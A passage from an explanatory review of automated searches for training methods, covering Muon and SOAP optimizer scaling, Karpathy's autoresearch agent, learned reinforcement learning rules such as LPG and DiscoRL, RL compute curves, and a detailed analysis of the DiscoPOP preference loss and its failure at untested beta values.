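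With Hyperball, Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion weights was 20 to 30 percent. It started slightly behind and moved ahead only as the learning rate came down, so early stopping would have eliminated it. At 8 billion weights it finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the settings for both runs were picked by hand. The earlier prediction that Muon would lose at 7 billion weights was probably due more to how Muon was combined with weight decay than to Muon itself.

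The largest comparison is *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Both Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW at training models with 8 to 72 billion weights on trillions of tokens. The difference mattered most with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results deteriorated. The team set learning rates by matching the typical size of the updates across optimizers. This is a reasonable shortcut at this scale, but it leaves more doubt about how much better Muon and SOAP are than about whether they are better.

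A stable advantage would also fit the simplest picture of how loss falls with compute. Suppose the loss is $L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$ for each optimizer, with the same $\alpha$ and a smaller $A$ for Muon. The compute that Muon saves is then the same factor at every size:

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{AdamW}}}{C_{\mathrm{Muon}}} = \left(\frac{A_{\mathrm{AdamW}}}{A_{\mathrm{Muon}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) fitted such curves and found an $\alpha$ of about 0.05 for both optimizers and a 1.55-fold saving. At that $\alpha$, an $A$ only about 2 percent lower is enough to produce the saving.

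An optimizer that needs fewer training steps does not always save time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon kept its advantage per step from 1.3 to 15 billion weights, but its extra computation and communication canceled some or all of the time saved. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that AdamW was ahead in elapsed time on small language models, where Muon's calculations took more than half the training time. Faster implementations can reduce this overhead.

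### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher who helped found OpenAI, used an AI agent to search for pretraining improvements. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), the agent repeatedly edits a single file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training code. After each edit, it trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text goes down. The agent is not allowed to change the file that measures that loss.

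*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 changes that helped. It ran them on a 12-layer model from nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small chatbots. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026) lists several of the changes. The agent added a missing multiplier to the normalization in attention, added regularization where there had been none, and improved AdamW's averaging constants and the starting weights. According to the same article, all the improvements carried over to a 24-layer model.

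Karpathy tested them together on nanochat's speed contest, which measures how long eight GPUs take to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.6 billion weights. The time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. A later round cut it to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*.

The agent judged every experiment on the same held-out text, so it may have kept some changes because they suited that text or scored well by chance. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which researchers withhold a second test set from the agent and use it only after the search. In the most restrictive version, the agent learns only whether a submission improved on the previous best, not its score.

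The contest's CORE score, which combines 22 benchmarks, partly substitutes for a second test set because the agent did not optimize it. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives an average CORE of 0.2571 for seven identical runs before the changes and 0.2690 for five runs after them, even though the later runs used about 8 percent fewer tokens per weight. The seven earlier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the entry covers only the combined effect of the 20 changes, so a few of them could be useless or even harmful at 24 layers without anyone noticing.

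The jump in scale was also small. Nanochat widens its models in proportion to their depth, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the number of weights by about eight. An early 24-layer run took $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly one two-millionth of the $10^{26}$ that a run near the frontier can take.

Many of the changes probably transferred because they repaired faults that the larger model shared, such as a missing multiplier. In that respect, part of the 11 percent resembles the speedup that Wen and colleagues got from fixing AdamW's learning rate. Settings whose best value depends on model size transfer less reliably. This had already happened with nanochat's batch size of half a million tokens, which was tuned on a 12-layer model. Karpathy later found that a 26-layer model did better with twice that, and the change, together with a slightly shorter run, cut the record at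 the time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours.

### Why the benefit is what gets lost

VeLO became visibly unstable, but Lion and Muon rarely do because their formulas limit the size of each update. Hidden failure is also unlikely, since the search selects for low loss on held-out text, which is what the developers want too. The margin over the baseline is the most fragile part, because a 2 percent improvement in loss can disappear when the best learning rate shifts, the dataset improves, or someone tunes AdamW properly.

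A single large run would not reveal this, but developers can get a warning without training the full-size model twice. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so training one model per method at a tenth of the target size adds only 2 percent to the compute of the final run. Doing the same at a thirtieth of the target size adds another 0.2 percent. Trying five learning rates per method at the larger size would bring the total to about 10 percent.

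If the margin shrinks from one size to the next, the developers can retune the new method or drop it. Karpathy expects AI companies to work much like this, with agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas on to larger ones. The trend across small sizes can still mislead, as it did when Lion's lead on books grew from 50 to 100 percent before the test on 300 billion tokens. Developers misled by such a trend usually still get a model about as good as AdamW would have produced, and they lose only the savings they had expected.

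## Reinforcement learning rules learned in games

A search over pretraining methods minimizes loss on held-out text, which is close to what developers want. Reinforcement learning has no such loss. The agent (the model in training) learns from the results of its own actions, so a bad learning rule also gives it bad experience to learn from. Researchers therefore score each candidate rule by the reward that agents trained with it end up earning. They mostly run these searches in games, where the reward is the number of points and experience is easy to generate.

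### Learned Policy Gradient

Most hand-designed rules combine a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state of the game, with a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. If an action turns out better than the value function predicted, the rule makes that action more likely. The value function learns partly from its own later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard rule of this kind.

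Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, let a search decide both what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions. Their agent outputs a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ and a vector $y_\theta(s)$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. An LSTM then reads 20 steps of play, from last to first. For each step it outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change in the direction

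$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

The update makes the chosen action more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The KL term pulls the agent's predictions toward $\hat y$, with a strength set by $\alpha_y$. This rule is called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). The outer search adjusts the LSTM's weights to increase the reward agents earn after several updates.

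The LSTM receives the reward, the probability of the chosen action, the agent's predictions for the current and next states, and little else. It does not receive the game's screen or list of actions, so the same rule can be applied to games with different screens and controls.

The predictions are hard to discover because they don't affect the policy until the LSTM uses them, and using them doesn't help while they are meaningless. Meta-training was unstable without several added penalties. In the finished rule, the predictions were large near rewarding states and spread to neighboring ones, much as a value function does. A small network could recover the true values from them almost as accurately as from a standard value function. It could also recover values that give less weight to distant rewards, which a standard value function does not capture. Replacing the learned predictions with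 a ready-made value function made meta-training stable but produced a worse rule.

### From toy worlds to Atari

LPG's meta-training used 15 toy environments. In some, the agent collects objects on a small grid. In others, its first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end of a chain of up to 50 steps. Most agents were lookup tables rather than neural networks. Meta-training took about 10 billion steps of play and one day on 16 TPU cores.

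The team then used LPG to train neural networks on 57 Atari games, and these agents beat human scores on 14 of them. LPG did worse than A2C overall, though it beat A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a mediocre policy in Yars' Revenge. Atari was not a fully independent test, because Oh and colleagues chose the final rule and its settings by their results on two of these games.

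### How DiscoRL works

Several members of the same Google DeepMind team later scaled up this approach. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, gives many of the details.

The search starts with a large population of agents, each playing its own game. Each agent outputs a policy, a prediction vector $y(s)$ for the current state, and a prediction vector $z(s,a)$ for each possible action. These vectors have no predefined meaning. The agent also makes two predictions that do, one of which is the value of each action.

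All the agents share one meta-network, which reads short stretches of play and outputs targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. Each agent then updates its own weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} + \sum_{f \in \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D\big(\hat f, f_\theta\big)\Big]$$

where $f$ stands in turn for the policy and the two prediction vectors, $D$ measures the distance between a target and the agent's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ trains the two predefined predictions. LPG specified only how much more or less likely to make the chosen action, whereas DiscoRL specifies a target for the whole policy.

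After the agents have made several updates, the search computes a meta-gradient for the meta-network's weights $\eta$:

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the reward, $\nabla_\eta\theta$ describes how a small change to the meta-network would have changed the agent's weights, and $\nabla_\theta J$ describes how the reward responds to those weights. Suppose a small increase in one number in the meta-network would have moved one agent weight by 0.2 times as much, and reward rises by 5 per unit of that weight. This path then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the meta-gradient. The search adds up all such paths, averages over the agents and uses the result to update the meta-network.

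The meta-network starts out random, so the first agents learn almost nothing. After discovery, developers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The unlabeled predictions contain information about events a moderate time ahead and often spike before a large reward. They also contain information about the policy's future entropy, which is how evenly the agent will spread its probability over the available actions. According to the reader's summary, they respond to different parts of the screen than the policy and value predictions do. Later predictions strongly influence earlier targets, so DiscoRL also discovered a form of bootstrapping.

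### Disco57 and Disco103

The team discovered the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. Its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) on those games was 13.86. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, so the agents typically beat random play by about 14 times as much as the human did. Disco57 reportedly outperformed every previously published rule, including MuZero, a DeepMind method that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

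That score does not measure transfer, because the search used the same games. Better evidence comes from benchmarks the search did not use. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods in the comparison. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, without any rewards or subtasks designed for that game.

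For the second rule, Disco103, the team added ProcGen and the 3D tasks of DMLab-30 to the discovery games. Disco103 scored about the same as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the article's main comparison. It reached human-level scores on Crafter and came close to MuZero on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, neither of which was in its training set.

Discovering Disco103 also took nearly twice as much computation (2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 for 64 hours) and used 206 agents instead of 128, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. But more computation alone would probably have raised the Atari score too, and that score barely changed.

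Oh and colleagues also report that DiscoRL worked for agents that had many more weights and trained on much more data than the agents used for discovery. VeLO failed at a similar step. A likely reason is that DiscoRL only sets targets for an agent's outputs and a standard optimizer computes the weight changes, so the learned part never has to handle the gradients and step sizes that change as a network gets wider.

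### Choosing the training environments

LPG's results had already suggested that variety in the training environments matters. As Oh and colleagues added toy environments in 2020, the number of Atari games on which LPG achieved superhuman scores rose quickly. The chains with delayed rewards helped most, although they don't resemble Atari games. Oh and colleagues suggested that a small set of environments might be enough if it captured the main difficulties of reinforcement learning.

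*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of training environments for LPG. It selected grid worlds by algorithmic regret, the gap in performance between an agent trained with the learned rule and one trained with a reference algorithm. A large gap indicates that the rule can still improve in that world. Of the selection measures it tested, only algorithmic regret consistently improved generalization.

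Environments can also be too similar, even when there are many of them. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The baseline was DQN, a well-known rule that learns to estimate the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. On four new games from the same generator, the discovered rule closed 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN. On each of six tasks designed by people, it scored above an untrained rule but below DQN. On a simulated moon landing, for example, it averaged 47 points and DQN averaged 188.

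All the generated games last 128 steps and give a reward at every step. In Acrobot, one of the human-designed tasks, an agent must build momentum to reach the goal. Agents trained with Gaspard's rule learned this in four of five runs, but slowly. Too little meta-training could also explain the gap, since Gaspard's search used 225 million steps of play and Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best form.

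### Disco103 on small agents

Gaspard also tested the released version of Disco103 on these six tasks. The agents were small networks trained for 4 million steps, while the agents used in DiscoRL's discovery learned from images for 20 to 200 million steps. DQN scored higher than Disco103 on four of the six tasks.

| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
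| Moon landing | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

On Breakout, Disco103 was barely better than an untrained rule, even though Breakout was one of its discovery games. Gaspard gave the agents the console's memory contents instead of images and used one learning rate for all the learned rules, so tuning might have helped. The result still shows that a discovered rule can lose its benefit on smaller models and shorter runs as well as on larger ones.

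Comparisons with hand-designed rules also depend on how researchers set up the baseline, as they did for Lion and Muon. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained agents to catch a falling object and reversed the controls halfway through. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, leading by 0.516 on Luo's measure. But DQN learned from a store of 100,000 past moves, many of them made before the reversal. When Luo shrank that store to match Disco103's, DQN led by 0.090.

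### What a game score leaves out

The meta-gradient reflects the agents' behavior only through the reward. If two rules produce agents with equal scores, the search does not favor the one whose agents play as the designers intended. Oh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a discovered algorithm might also absorb unintended biases from its training environments. Even with a sensible reward, the score can hide a decline in an agent's own ability.

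In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066 over a short training run. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the pair scored 0.119 less than the two had before any training. The partner's learning had hidden the fact that the agent was no better on its own, and perhaps worse. Some of the drop may reflect the agent's reliance on its partner's new habits, which the team score also didn't reveal.

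Hand-designed rules have the same weakness. In a cramped version of the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, scored 18.49 with their usual partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. A developer who wanted agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners would have to test them with such partners, whichever rule trained them.

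This failure is easy to miss, even though the reward is an exact count. Preference losses for language models, some of which researchers first learned in the physics simulator MuJoCo, are proxies for judgments that are much harder to quantify.

### Rules that people can read

If developers can read a rule, they can look for behavior that small tests didn't trigger. They can do little of this with the DiscoRL meta-network, because it is a neural network whose outputs can be studied only through experiments. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) instead evolved loss functions written as formulas. Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the classic form of bootstrapping. Starting from DQN, it found two formulas that also worked well on Atari games. People could read both and see that they resembled recent human-designed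 fixes for DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways to search for reinforcement learning rules. They trained neural networks to act as rules, then either trained new networks to imitate them (distillation) or fitted formulas to their outputs. They also had a language model propose rules as code.

| Search method | Experience needed | Transfer to new environments | Readability |
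|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | High | Can overfit, but copes best with many inputs | Bad |
| Distillation into a network of the same size | None extra | Sometimes slightly better than the original | Bad |
| Formula fitted to the network | None extra | Fails with more than a few inputs | Medium |
| Language-model proposals | Low | Best for simple rules, poor with many inputs | Good |

The language model's replacement for part of PPO did worse than the neural network in the training environments but best in new ones. The replacement stayed close to PPO, which people had already shown to work in many settings. Chen and colleagues, who discovered Lion, had suggested that formulas should generalize better than networks. Goldie and colleagues found that fitted formulas did not generalize better, and two of the formulas produced invalid numbers in new environments.

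There was thus some tradeoff between how readable a rule was and how wide a range of inputs it could use. One optimizer had 20 inputs, including how long training had lasted and how inactive the unit fed by each weight had become. The neural network could combine them into a working rule, but the language model could not. Goldie and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now an old model, so current ones may handle more inputs. They also ran each search only once, and the language model's optimizers benefited from a learning rate tuned for each environment.

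### Compute curves for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same question about short and long runs, even when people design the rules. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights to solve math problems, with a reward that depended on whether the final answer was correct. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

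$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score and $C$ is the compute used so far. The ceiling $A$ is the score that training would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which training has achieved half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

A recipe with a small $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ looks good early even if its ceiling is low. With batches of 512 answers, the fitted values were $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 2{,}818$ GPU-hours, $B = 1.77$ and $A = 0.605$. With 2,048 answers, they were 10,909, 1.70 and 0.645. If both runs start at a score of 0.20, the formula gives 0.46 for the small batch and 0.27 for the large one after 4,000 GPU-hours, so a search that compared them then would pick the small batch. The curves cross at about 40,000 GPU-hours, and at 100,000 the large batch leads by 0.63 to 0.60.

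Several other choices changed the ceiling. In one recipe, computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Most of the popular adjustments, such as changing how rewards are normalized, mainly affected how fast training approached the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. A curve fitted to its first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The power law that researchers usually fit to pretraining would have predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, but the real curve leveled off near 0.65.

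The method requires a run long enough for its curve to bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears late, after more training than most developers can afford. Its math forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but its forecasts for coding and planning were less accurate.

Each curve also describes one model, so it can't predict what a larger model will do. ScaleRL worked well on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, but GSPO, a rival loss function, did not. GSPO had sometimes diverged on the 8-billion-weight model, where restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem, but repeated restarts didn't help on Scout.

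Small batches caused a less visible problem. Results on separate benchmarks stopped improving while scores on held-out problems from the training set kept rising. A developer who followed only the fitted curve would have kept paying for more training after the gains stopped carrying over to other problems.

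## DiscoPOP and other searched preference losses

A program can't measure helpfulness or honesty by simple counting, so developers often train for them with preference data. Loss functions for this training can be as short as one line of code, which makes them easy to search for automatically. In 2024, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write about 100 of them. One of these, DiscoPOP (discovered preference optimization), is the clearest case of an alignment loss found by search, and it breaks down at settings that weren't tested during the search.

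### How DPO works

The search started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same aim as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: a high $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The model that best meets this aim has a known formula. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $y$,

$$\pi^*(y|q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|q)\; e^{\,r(q,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives to the answer, and $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

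$$r(q,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$$

A model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model. The term with $Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the difference in reward is $\beta\rho$, with

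$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|q)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. DPO assumes that a rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\rho)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\beta\rho) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}\big)$$

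Suppose the starting model gives the chosen answer a log probability of −120 and the rejected one −115. After some training, both are at −118. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so $\rho$ is 5. With $\beta = 0.05$, $\beta\rho$ is 0.25, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.576. With $\beta = 0.01$, $\rho$ would have to reach 25 for the same loss.

Other functions of $\beta\rho$ give other methods. A hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\beta\rho)$, gives SLiC, and a squared loss gives IPO. Lu and colleagues searched for new functions to use as the loss.

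### A hundred losses from GPT-4

GPT-4 received the code and scores of four existing losses, with a request to write a new one. If the new code failed a quick test, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Otherwise, a program trained a model with the new loss, sent GPT-4 the score and requested another loss.

Each training run started from the same Gemma model with 7 billion weights, already partly fine-tuned on example conversations. It made two passes over about 7,000 preference pairs, using the same settings as DPO, including $\beta = 0.05$. Each run took half an hour on eight GPUs. The score came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

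Unlike the optimizer searches, this search therefore did not need a tiny stand-in model. But it covered only one starting model, one dataset, one test and one value of $\beta$.

GPT-4 wrote a short rationale before each proposal and sometimes misread the scores. For example, it wrote that its first proposal, DPO with a fixed margin, had beaten the hinge and squared losses, although the proposal scored 7.71 and those losses had scored 7.88 and 7.84. It still made some use of the scores, since its proposals in a side experiment on image classification improved less without them. Losses from that experiment, selected in training runs of five passes over the data, also worked in runs of 100 passes and on other network designs.

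### Search rank and held-out rank

Lu and colleagues then tested the best losses on tasks not used in the search. One was AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to GPT-4's. In another, models summarized Reddit posts, and the judge compared their summaries with ones that people had preferred.

| Loss | MT-Bench, used in the search | AlpacaEval wins against GPT-4 (%) | Wins against human-preferred summaries (%) |
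|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 84.71 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 | 81.87 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 88.54 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 85.03 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 | 86.33 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 87.63 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 | 79.84 |
| DPO (baseline) | 7.888 | 11.23 | 88.27 |

The winner of the search, DBAQL, did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval and clearly worse on the summaries. Across the seven discovered losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench, the search score, and AlpacaEval is 0.32, and between MT-Bench and the summaries it is exactly 0. The correlation between the two held-out tests is higher, at 0.68. Seven losses are too few for precise correlations, but MT-Bench seems to rank the losses differently from the held-out tests.

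DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven in the search. Lu and colleagues singled it out after seeing the held-out results, partly because of its unusual shape. That made the held-out tests a second round of selection, so DiscoPOP's results on them are probably slightly inflated.

Even taken at face value, DiscoPOP's advantage over DPO is small. Its lead on AlpacaEval is 2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point on each figure, and DPO did slightly better on the summaries. The clearest gain came in comparisons with the starting model. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, DiscoPOP won 65.2 percent of these and DPO 63.3, with standard errors of only 0.3. But those errors don't include variation between training runs. The paper also tested a second DPO model, the official release of the recipe that Lu and colleagues had reproduced. It won 59.9 percent, so the two DPO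 models differ by more than DPO and DiscoPOP do.

### How much luck a search can pick up

MT-Bench grades 160 answers, two per question, on a scale up to 10. DBAQL's lead of 0.09 over DPO comes to about 14 points in total across those answers.

The two DPO models help to put a size on the noise here as well, since they scored 7.888 and 7.810. If that gap is typical, a single score has a random error with a standard deviation $s_e$ of about 0.055. This is a crude estimate from one pair of models. The best of $n$ equally good candidates then lands, on average, at

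$$\mathbb{E}[\text{top score}] \approx \text{average} + c_n\, s_e, \qquad c_{10} \approx 1.5,\quad c_{100} \approx 2.5$$

With 100 equally good candidates, luck alone would put the top score 0.14 above their shared average. Many of GPT-4's losses were worse than DPO and had little chance of winning, so 100 is too high a count of the real contenders. But even with ten losses exactly as good as DPO, the top score would be about 0.085 above DPO's, which is nearly all of DBAQL's lead.

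How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how much the candidates truly differ. If their true quality has a standard deviation $s_q$, and both quality and error follow a bell curve, a candidate that scored $\Delta$ above average has an expected true lead of

$$\frac{s_q^2}{s_q^2 + s_e^2}\;\Delta$$

When $s_q$ and $s_e$ are equal, half of the lead disappears on a retest. Retraining the ten best losses with five random seeds each would have taken 25 hours on the same machine, half as long as the search's 100 runs. Research agents can increase the part of a lead that comes from luck if they run one recipe with several seeds and keep the best result.

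### The shape of the DiscoPOP loss

DiscoPOP blends DPO's loss with an exponential one. Writing $x$ for $\beta\rho$,

$$f(x) = \big(1-\sigma(x/\tau)\big)\,\log(1+e^{-x}) \;+\; \sigma(x/\tau)\; e^{-x}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

DPO's loss dominates when the model favors the rejected answer ($x$ is negative), and the exponential loss dominates when it favors the chosen one. The constant $\tau$ sets how abruptly the loss switches between the two.

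Suppose a pair has moved slightly in the right direction, to $\rho = 1.5$ with $\beta = 0.05$. Then $x$ is 0.075, $x/\tau$ is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82. The loss is 0.18 × 0.656 + 0.82 × 0.928, or about 0.878. Although the pair has improved, its loss is higher than the 0.847 it had at the start of training, when $x$ was 0.

The table gives more values, calculated from the published formula.

| $x$ | $\rho$ at $\beta = 0.05$ | $\rho$ at $\beta = 0.01$ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
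|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −2 | −10 | 0.744 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.075 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.656 | 0.878 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 15 | 0.621 | 0.849 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 30 | 0.554 | 0.740 |

The blend causes the bump. Near $x = 0$ the exponential loss is about 1 and DPO's is about 0.7, so a move toward the chosen answer shifts weight onto the larger of the two. The slope at the start is

$$f'(0) = \frac{1-\ln 2}{4\tau} - \frac{3}{4} \approx +0.78$$

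compared with −0.5 for DPO. Training moves each pair toward lower loss, so DiscoPOP's first updates push the model toward the rejected answers. In that direction the loss falls to a low point of 0.786 at $x = -0.119$. In the other direction it climbs to a barrier of 0.878 at $x = 0.072$ and only then begins to fall. A $\tau$ of just over 0.1 would have made the slope at the start level.

Lu and colleagues report the same two turning points and suggest that the dip may help by acting as a curriculum, adding randomness or catching mislabeled examples. In one experiment, 1.35 percent of the training pairs ended up between the two turning points, and the answers in those pairs were much closer in quality than in the rest. The theoretical analysis in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) covers a broad family of preference losses but not DiscoPOP, because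 it assumes that the slope at the start is negative for smooth losses.

Training still worked at $\beta = 0.05$, probably because the barrier there is low, at $\rho = 1.44$. Since $\rho$ adds up small changes over every token of two answers, the ordinary fluctuations of training can move most pairs past it. The one warning in the training records was DiscoPOP's accuracy at ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one, which was the worst of the four losses Lu and colleagues plotted.

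### Values of β that the search never tried

The barrier's position in $\rho$ depends on $\beta$, which developers routinely tune. At $\beta = 0.01$, the barrier moves out to $\rho = 7.2$. Crossing it on a 60-token review requires shifting the chosen text relative to the rejected one by an average of 0.12 per token, compared with 0.024 at $\beta = 0.05$.

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, using nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 5. From 0.025 to 1.0, DiscoPOP converged and generally earned a higher reward than DPO. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, even though the training pairs marked positive ones as better. They suspect the model had settled in the dip to the left of the starting point, and the calculation supports this.

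The loss curve of such a run could look fine. The loss is 0.847 at the start and 0.786 in the dip, so it falls while the model learns the wrong preference. At $\beta = 0.01$, a pair on the correct side would need a $\rho$ of about 24 before its loss fell below the loss in the dip. Lu and colleagues noticed the failure because a separate classifier was scoring the reviews. Accuracy on the preference pairs would also have revealed it quickly, but people usually watch the loss first. If the pairs had marked refusals of dangerous requests as the better answers, the same failure would have favored compliance.

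With $\beta$ at 2.5 and 5, the failure was visible. The loss spiked, then read zero, and the model's outputs became invalid numbers. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a large gradient around the bump and suggest capping gradients. Another possible cause is numerical overflow. When $x$ is very negative, the code multiplies a huge exponential by a blend weight of almost zero. Below about $x = -89$, the exponential exceeds the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and the computer multiplies infinity by zero, which yields an invalid number. At $\beta = 2.5$, $x$ falls that low when $\rho$ is about −36, which a badly disrupted model could reach, but at $\beta = 0.05$, $\rho$ would have to be about −1,800.

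Another flaw in GPT-4's original code was that its blend weight, $\sigma(\rho)$, left out $\beta$, so the loss changed shape whenever $\beta$ changed. Lu and colleagues corrected this by hand, with $\tau = 0.05$, before the movie-review experiment. The two versions are identical at $\beta = 0.05$, so no search score could have revealed the difference. The correction didn't help at low $\beta$. By the same kind of calculation, the original code would have put the barrier at about $\rho = 3.4$ when $\beta$ is 0.01, less than half as far out as in the corrected version.

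Because DiscoPOP is a readable formula, anyone can plot it for a new $\beta$ before training. Checking that the loss has a negative slope at the start of training would have flagged DiscoPOP during the search.

### Later searches

Later searches are more elaborate but don't always fix the problem of selection. *AutoPref* (2026) uses a language model to write two programs, one that defines what to learn from a preference pair and one that sets the pair's weight, and selects both through short training runs. It applies them to combinatorial optimization, where a program can compute how good a solution is, so at least the score is reliable.

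In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Their agents tried 63 variants on a math model with 1.5 billion weights. The best one raised a weighted average of six math benchmarks, the same score that had guided the search, from 47.8 to 52.5. The team leaves tests at other model sizes to future work.

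Most of the 4.6-point gain comes from five problems on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem contest. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 26.7 to 43.3 percent, or from 8 problems to 13. The benchmark has a weight of 0.2, so this increase contributes 3.3 points.

One of the two ideas behind the winner is also less new than it sounds. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average $\mu$ by the group's standard deviation. The new variant divides by an "analytic" one instead, but for $G$ rewards $r_i$

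$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i r_i^2 - \mu^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i-\mu)^2$$

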